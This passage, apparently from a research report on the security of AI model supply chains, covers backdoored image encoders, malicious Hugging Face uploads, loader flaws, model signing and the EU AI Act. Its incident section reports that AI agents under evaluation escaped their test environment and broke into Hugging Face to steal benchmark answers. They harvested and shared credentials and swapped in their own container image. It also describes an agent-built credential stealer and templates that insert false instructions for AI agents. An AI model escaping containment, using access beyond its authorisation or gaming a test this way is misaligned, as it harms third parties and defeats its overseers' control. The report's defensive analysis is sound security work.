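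Twelve interviews can show how people reason, but not how common each habit is. They also predate DINOv3 and much of the hub's growth. Their findings contrast with the code study, where no recurring pattern checked a file's origin. Both findings could be true if people judge a model's origin by reading its page and then trust the name. But the same name can later lead to a different file unless the programmer specifies a version. Hugging Face recommends fixing the version and reviewing any code in the repository, as Nguyen and colleagues note, but does not require either.

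Names and labels can also make people overconfident. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that security-related wording in settings and documentation, such as "safe mode", strongly affected how safe they felt. The team had found ways to run an attacker's code despite safe mode. A "Safe" label beside an encoder could similarly mislead people who take it as a judgement of the model's behaviour.

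Online discussions provide a much larger sample. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and related GitHub projects for *Securing the AI Supply Chain*. A search for security terms such as "vulnerability" matched only about 1% of them. The team then trained a language model to recognise security discussions without relying on those words, and it selected 312,868 posts, or 14%.

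That total depends on a broad definition of security, which includes accidental faults that make a system unreliable or unavailable. The team also tested the classifier on only 100 posts, of which 18 were about security, so its accuracy on the full collection is uncertain.

The researchers read 753 of the selected posts and identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. Incompatible software packages and unsafe file loading were among the most common problems. Developers often had concrete fixes for faulty software, but they had few for problems in the models and data, and many of those were indirect.

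Posts like these can only cover problems that somebody noticed. Harmful code may slow down a computer or trigger a virus scanner, which gives the user something to report. But when a backdoor causes a wrong label, the user would probably take it for an ordinary classification error.

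## Incidents on public model hubs

Hub-wide scans look for dangerous files that users uploaded normally. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face's own systems, which raised the possibility that they had also altered files from trusted publishers.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a malicious dataset exploited flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. This let the intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, run code on Hugging Face's servers, collect credentials and move into several internal groups of machines. The company had confirmed that the intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services, but it did not yet know whose system it was.

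Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The agents escaped the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's answers, and broke in to get them.

OpenAI released its final report in late August, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). In it, OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production dataset servers. The agents had full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and shared the credentials with one another.

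The agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft request to merge new code. The request was closed without a merge, so the change never reached a released product. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the company's review, which confirmed the write access but found no unauthorised changes to the code. Both accounts can be true if the review covered only what remained after the agents' branch was gone.

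Hugging Face published its timeline on 27 July as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary, which reports that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. The company does not say how many people this affected. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the count of five datasets understates how far the agents got, since one secret object they read contained 136 keys.

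No image encoder was involved. In its first statement, Hugging Face said it had verified that its published packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run) were clean, but for public models it said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering". By 27 July, it had stated that public models were unaffected.

The agents wanted test answers, and that aim may have protected the models as much as any defence did. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agents made every destructive cloud request as a simulation. A criminal with the same access might have been less careful.

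Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. Several of its systems had produced warnings earlier, but nothing had combined them into an urgent alert. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended.

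### What a changed checkpoint would have meant

Nobody has shown that the agents could have overwritten a popular checkpoint. But an intruder who could do so could have replaced the weights with an altered version of the same size and format, like the republisher in the BadEncoder experiments, and the file would still have carried the original owner's name.

The altered file would have spread quickly. In June 2026, Hugging Face served CLIP ViT-L/14 about 276,000 times a day and DINOv3's ViT-L about 13,000 times. Programs set to download a fixed earlier version would normally have kept getting the old file. An intruder could have restored the original after a few hours, leaving the altered copy only on the machines that had downloaded it in the meantime.

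Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the change, because BadEncoder hardly affects accuracy on clean inputs. A user could have noticed a new entry in the repository's history, although an intruder who controlled the hub's storage might not have left one. The most reliable sign would have been a checksum that differed from that of an earlier download. A first-time downloader would have needed a checksum that the owner had published outside the hub, since an intruder could change both the file and the checksum displayed beside it.

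The same agents carried out a substitution of this kind inside OpenAI's network. They made an internal server store their own container image under the name of a trusted one, so any machine requesting the trusted image could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did, but the substitution shows that a name alone is a weak guarantee of what a file contains.

### Malicious uploads in October and November 2026

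Most attackers do not need to break into a hub, because anyone can open an account and upload files. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026) describes a campaign that impersonated Qwen2, a family of language models from Alibaba. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) covers a credential stealer that an AI agent published on 24 November. Two days later, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious ones, as described in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026).

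| Files posed as | Found by | Repositories | Known exposure | Image encoder involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen2 test models | Pluto Security | 31, from seven accounts | More than 32,000 downloads | No |
| Llama and Mistral language models | JFrog | 13, including test uploads | No known victim | No |
| Language models in GGUF format | Düzgün | 5 | 2,428 downloads | No |

The most popular fake Qwen2 repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. Its code installed a cryptocurrency miner on the victim's machine, and some versions also gave the attacker remote control. The code ran only if the user had enabled the option that lets a repository run its own Python. Hugging Face's scanners missed it because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the harmful code was ordinary Python.

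Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. At least some machines ran the code. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator noticed. The payments and mining activity are better evidence of harm than the download count, which does not show how many people enabled the option.

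An AI agent built to attack computer systems created the credential stealer under the direction of someone JFrog could not identify. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the file on its own machine and published its own passwords and keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second fake model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The hub disabled all 13 repositories that day, and the places where stolen data would have appeared were empty.

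The five models from the scan used GGUF, a format meant mainly for running language models on personal computers. Two of them had a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the loading software never reads. The attacker later rewrote the template that prepares each conversation, so that the model would begin its replies with a command that started the hidden program. In the other campaign, a phrase in the user's message made the template insert false instructions for AI agents.

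The hidden-program attack would not work unchanged on DINOv3's weights, because the safetensors loader rejects a file that contains anything beyond the weights listed in its header, and an image encoder has no conversation template. Düzgün's scanner looks for suspicious templates and hidden data, so it would miss a BadEncoder backdoor, as the hub's own scanners do.

Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but that is the number of downloads, and the number of people may be much lower. Attackers can also inflate download counts. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake OpenAI repository that showed 244,000 downloads. According to Claw Times, most of the 667 accounts that had liked it seemed to be automatically generated, and the downloads may have been inflated too. People use download counts to judge whether a repository is genuine, so an inflated count can help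 deceive them.

Some abuse of the hub involves no models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (small hosted applications) that advertised fake cheats for computer games. Such cases count as incidents on the hub but provide no evidence about the safety of its encoders.

### Flaws in the loading software

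The fake Qwen2 models worked only when users allowed repository code to run. In 2026, the security company Zafran found flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, that let such code run without that permission. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that the library is downloaded about seven million times a month.

The library first checked whether a repository contained its own code and then loaded the code in a separate step, so a malicious repository could pass the check and still run code on the user's machine. One of the flaws depended on changing the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. Someone in control of a popular repository could change it briefly, catch a few of the many people downloading it, and change it back, though targeting any single victim this way seems impractical.

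| Library | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusers | Versions before 0.38.0 | Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026 |
| Transformers | Not stated in Mascellino's account | Hugging Face had acknowledged the flaw by late July |

Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March and published its findings on 27 July. Users had nearly three months to update before the details became public. The flaw in Transformers matters more for image encoders, because many people load DINOv3 and CLIP through that library. Mascellino reports no attacks that used these flaws.

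### Abandoned account names

A repository's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that strangers could register the names of deleted accounts. The new owner could then upload a different model to the old address, and programs still using that address would download it.

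Models that had moved to another account had a similar problem. Hugging Face redirects requests from a model's old address to its new one, but if the original account no longer existed, someone else could register its name and recreate the old address, which stopped the redirect. Unit 42 demonstrated this takeover on Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues, where its harmless test code ran after a model was deployed from the catalogue. Google then began checking daily for models whose original accounts no longer existed.

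Unit 42 controlled the uploads, so this was a demonstration and not a known attack on the public. It was not specific to image encoders, but it applies to any model that people load by name. Meta's account is unlikely to disappear, so the risk is greater for conversions and specialised encoders that one person uploaded and later abandoned. After such a takeover, a program that requests a specific version by its unique identifier would normally fail, alerting its owner, because the new repository would not contain that version.

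### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

Problems can also enter the supply chain through the training data. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, was a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, with their captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the list just before the report came out.

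Thiel used databases of fingerprints of known abuse images, and also used CLIP feature vectors to find pictures similar to confirmed ones. The counts refer to entries in the list, not children. The children in the pictures were the first people harmed, and they were data donors only because someone else had put images of their abuse online. Teams that had downloaded the pictures had also unknowingly obtained illegal material.

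In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. It urged everyone who still had the original dataset to switch to the new version.

The incident directly involved image encoders, because LAION and others had already trained open versions of CLIP on LAION-2B, the English-language part of the collection. These encoders stayed on Hugging Face after the withdrawal, and cleaning the list did not change them. Thiel's recommendations on models focused on image generators, which can produce new abuse images, whereas an encoder outputs only feature vectors.

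The removed links made up about one in 2.6 million entries and stayed in the list for well over a year. More than a thousand images that any reviewer would have rejected went unnoticed for that long, so a casual inspection is unlikely to find the few hundred ordinary-looking pictures that caption poisoning needs.

### Why the cases give no rate

Düzgün found five malicious models among the 3,273,389 repositories scanned, or about one in 655,000. This figure doesn't measure the share of dangerous models on Hugging Face, because the scan covered only particular tricks in one file format, on one day, after the hub had already removed the repositories that JFrog found.

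Chance also affected which cases came to light, since some were discovered through mistakes that more careful attackers would have avoided. Pluto Security found the first wave of fake Qwen2 models because the attacker had left backup files in a test account, and the AI agent exposed itself by stealing its own keys.

The number of cases that people notice is the true number multiplied by the chance of noticing each one. If there were 100 malicious uploads and a 5% chance of noticing each, people would find about five, the same as with ten uploads and a 50% chance. These reports include no cases of altered image encoders, but none of the searches behind them tested how an encoder responds to images. The searches therefore had almost no chance of detecting a backdoor in the weights, and would have found none whether such encoders were absent or common.

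## What signatures, documentation and law can establish

Behavioural tests can miss a backdoor, and a file's description on a hub can be wrong. Signatures, documentation and legal duties give a downstream owner other reasons to trust a model, but each supports a narrower claim than its name suggests.

### What each safeguard can prove

The checksums mentioned earlier are digests, short strings that a hash function computes from a file. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same digest, so a file whose digest matches the one Meta computed is identical to Meta's. But an intruder who controls a hub can replace both the file and the digest shown there.

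A digital signature removes that weakness. The publisher signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives out a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file.

An attestation is a signed statement about a model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds. Integrity claims give the model's digest, provenance claims give the process and inputs that produced the model, and property claims give facts such as a test score. A training attestation is a provenance claim that links the weights to data and code.

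| Safeguard | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches a known digest | The digest may come from an intruder |
| Signature | A certain key or account signed the file | The signer may have altered the weights |
| Training attestation | The signer states which data and code produced the weights | The data may be poisoned, or the statement false |
| Signed test score | The signer states how well the model performed | The test may contain no trigger |
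| Component list | The publisher supplied certain details | The details may be false |
| Safetensors | The weights file runs no code when loaded | The weights may hold a backdoor |

Signatures, documentation and law do not establish that a model's weights behave well. BadEncoder barely changes accuracy on clean inputs, so a signed accuracy score for an altered encoder could be true. A truthful attestation of data and code would not reveal the lattice-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues either, because it is hidden in the random numbers used in training.

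CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, but in the same paper it states that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. That doesn't follow, because a valid signature on a harmful encoder is evidence of who released it.

### How model signing works

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. The signing program first computes a digest for each file in the repository. To save time on a large file, it can split the file into chunks $C_1,\dots,C_n$, hash them in parallel and then hash the joined results:

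$$d = H\big(H(C_1)\,\|\,\cdots\,\|\,H(C_n)\big)$$

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. The program lists all the digests in a manifest and signs it, so one signature covers the weights, the configuration and anything else listed. The signature goes in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to change the model.

The publisher can sign with a long-lived private key, but a thief who copied that key could sign malicious models. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, avoids this problem by using temporary keys. The publisher logs in to an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. The certificate typically expires after about ten minutes, and the publisher doesn't need the private key after signing.

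Sigstore also records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but no deletions. The log can't stop someone who breaks into the publisher's account from signing a bad model, but it leaves a public trace. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name. The trace helps only if someone at the company is watching the log.

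To verify a download, the user's program checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the digest of every file and compares the results with those listed in the manifest. The user also has to specify whose signature they expect, because an impostor can put a valid signature on a fake model, and the program can detect this only from the signer's name.

### A signed DINOv3 checkpoint and a converted copy

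Suppose Meta had signed its ViT-L repository in this way. If an intruder then replaced the weights with a BadEncoder version, the digest would change and verification would fail. Verification would also fail if the intruder changed only the configuration file, provided the manifest listed it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave templates and metadata unsigned.

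If verification succeeds, the downstream owner knows that Meta signed exactly these files, but not whether someone posted poisoned pictures on Instagram before Meta collected its training set, or whether an employee altered the weights before signing. To reduce the risk of such alteration, CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication.

If the owner downloads timm's converted copy instead, Meta's signature cannot cover it, because even a faithful conversion changes the bytes. Timm's maintainer could add a new signature to prove who released the copy, but it would not show that the weights came from Meta's file.

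*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines this gap for language models in the GGUF format, where conversion usually includes rounding the weights to fewer bits. Of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 contained a usable file. None of these recorded everything needed to reproduce its file exactly, partly because the format has no field for the compiler and its settings.

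The files may still be reproducible when a record is missing. In a trial on four repositories, the published details alone reproduced none of the main compressed files. Once Liu and Tsai supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the rounding recipe for each block of weights, seven of eight files matched bit for bit. A conversion that only renames and rearranges weights, as timm's largely seems to do, should be easier to repeat because it involves no rounding. The converter could sign a record of the input's digest, the conversion code and the settings, so that anyone could rerun the conversion and compare the results.

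Fine-tuning raises the same problem to a degree that depends on the method. Linear probing leaves the encoder file unchanged, so the downstream owner can ship Meta's signed file alongside a head that they sign themselves. Low-rank adaptation also allows this if the owner stores the correction separately. Full fine-tuning produces new weights that need a new signature and a signed link to the parent model. Outsiders can seldom check that link by repeating the training, because the downstream data is often private. They have to trust the fine-tuner's claim, and for a model with several ancestors they have to trust several people. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that current multi-party signing schemes quickly become complicated as the number of parties grows.

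### The case for signing now

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, argue that attackers already exploit weaknesses in the supply chain and that publishers should start signing models without waiting for better tools. They cite Certificate Transparency as a precedent, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Engineers created it after intruders broke into the certificate company DigiNotar in 2011. The logs let website operators discover false certificates but don't prevent them.

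Meiklejohn and colleagues consider the objections that other problems are more urgent, that the tools are still changing and that signing adds too much overhead. Their answer to the last objection is convincing. On a powerful server, hashing and signing the 26.89-gigabyte language model Falcon-7B, which is almost exactly the size of timm's largest DINOv3 file, took 1.58 seconds. The largest model they tried, at 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes. An ordinary computer would be slower, mainly because it reads from disk more slowly. Because the tools are still changing, they propose building signing into hubs rather than machine-learning libraries.

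The objection about urgency is stronger. Signatures would help against an intruder who overwrites a trusted checkpoint, but no one has been shown to have done this to a popular encoder. They would help less against the fake Qwen2 models, because the person who made them could have signed them from the accounts used to upload them.

The paper's other proposal, which concerns data donors, is for the model owner to publish a commitment to the training set before release. This is a single digest computed by combining the digests of all the images in a tree. The owner could later prove that a given picture was or wasn't in the set without revealing the others. For a set the size of DINOv3's, a basic proof of this type needs only about 31 digests, one for each level of the tree. Meiklejohn and colleagues took 96 seconds to build a commitment to 100 million entries, the largest that fitted in their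 computer's memory.

Such a proof covers only the list that the owner committed to, so a dishonest owner could leave pictures off the list and still train on them. Ruling this out requires proof of the training run itself, and Meiklejohn and colleagues found no method that is practical for large models. Proof that a donor's original photograph is absent from the list also doesn't rule out a resized copy, because the two files have different exact digests.

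### Who signs and who checks

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its article *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The article illustrates the "Signed" badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify NGC models with Nvidia's certificate, so the badge shows that Nvidia published this copy but does not prove that Meta made the weights.

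Google's security team tested automatic signing on Kaggle. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the prototype signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity, and the hub then runs its own check and displays the result. Publishers don't have to do anything extra, which should help adoption. But anyone who gets hold of an uploader's login, as OpenAI's agents did on Hugging Face, can also get a valid signature.

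CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model is true only if the publisher signs under an identity that the hub does not control and the user verifies the signature independently of the hub.

Hugging Face has its own option for signing changes to a repository, but fewer than 2% of models used it, according to research from 2023 and 2024 that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that even when producers sign their models, the operators who download and run them still have to set up verification by hand. That fits the code study, in which no common loading pattern checked a model's origin.

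### Model cards and component lists

A model card is the description on a model's page, written for people. A bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and licence, in a form that software can read. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.70.

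The average score makes the documentation look more complete than it is, because every list gets 20 points for basic structural fields. The model-card category, worth 30 points, contributed fewer than six on average. About 73% of the lists included a licence, 39% named a dataset and 25% gave training settings. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions had any real content. The tool may have caused some of the gaps, since it filled in the field for a model's domain only four times.

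A complete list can also be wrong, because the score counts filled-in fields without checking their accuracy. The copy of DINOv3 whose tag names the wrong parent model would still get credit for that field.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined models labelled with one of three common permissive licences. They found that 95.8% lacked the licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications built on models with complete notices, 5.75% preserved them. However, 74.2% of the applications had both a licence text and a copyright notice for their own work, so the problem seems to lie in the habits of model publishers.

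### What safe formats and scanners leave

Safetensors stops a weights file from running hidden code, but running the network still requires code from elsewhere. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes weights-only files as shifting trust to the architecture, preprocessing and libraries that users obtain separately.

Hub scanners mostly look for known attack techniques. After researchers disclosed a flaw in Keras's supposedly safe file format in early 2025, Hugging Face added detection rules from Protect AI, but other scanners on the hub still missed the attack weeks later. Digregorio and colleagues therefore built a tool that runs each model and checks whether it opens files, contacts the network or starts programs in ways that a model normally wouldn't. They observed no errors on test sets that included 77,974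 models from Hugging Face and 31 demonstration attacks. But like the file scanners, the tool would miss a backdoor in an encoder's weights.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems, so a model owner's duties depend on how the law classifies the encoder. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be integrated into many downstream systems. The definition mentions self-supervised training at scale and does not require a model to generate text or images. Recital 98 adds that models trained this way with at least a billion parameters should count. On that reading, DINOv3's 7-billion-parameter model qualifies, but the status of the 307-million-parameter ViT-L is less clear.

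The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give an indicative test for general-purpose models, which requires more than 10²³ training operations and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. An encoder that outputs only feature vectors fails this test at any size. DINOv3 therefore probably falls outside the general-purpose rules, but the guidelines allow for exceptions and do not bind the courts, and the wording of the AI Act leaves room to argue otherwise.

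Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The provider must also write technical documentation and inform downstream developers, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. Under Article 113, these rules have applied since 2 August 2025, twelve days before Meta released DINOv3. It is uncertain whether Meta's licence counts as open-source under the Act, because it prohibits certain uses.

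Other duties arise when someone builds an encoder into a high-risk system, such as a cancer classifier that needs outside certification as a medical device. Article 15 requires the system's provider to guard, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. Article 25(4) requires component suppliers to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. It exempts components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models. If DINOv3 is not a general-purpose model and its licence qualifies, the classifier's maker must deal with the risk of a tampered encoder but has no right under this article to Meta's help.

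Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most high-risk duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives authorities time to finish the technical standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment did not withdraw any rules already in force, so the general-purpose rules still apply.

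Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few downstream owners will come near that threshold. They become providers of AI systems much more easily, because the Act applies that term to anyone who develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name. A company that sells a cancer classifier built on DINOv3 under its own name is the classifier's provider, even if it trained only a linear head.
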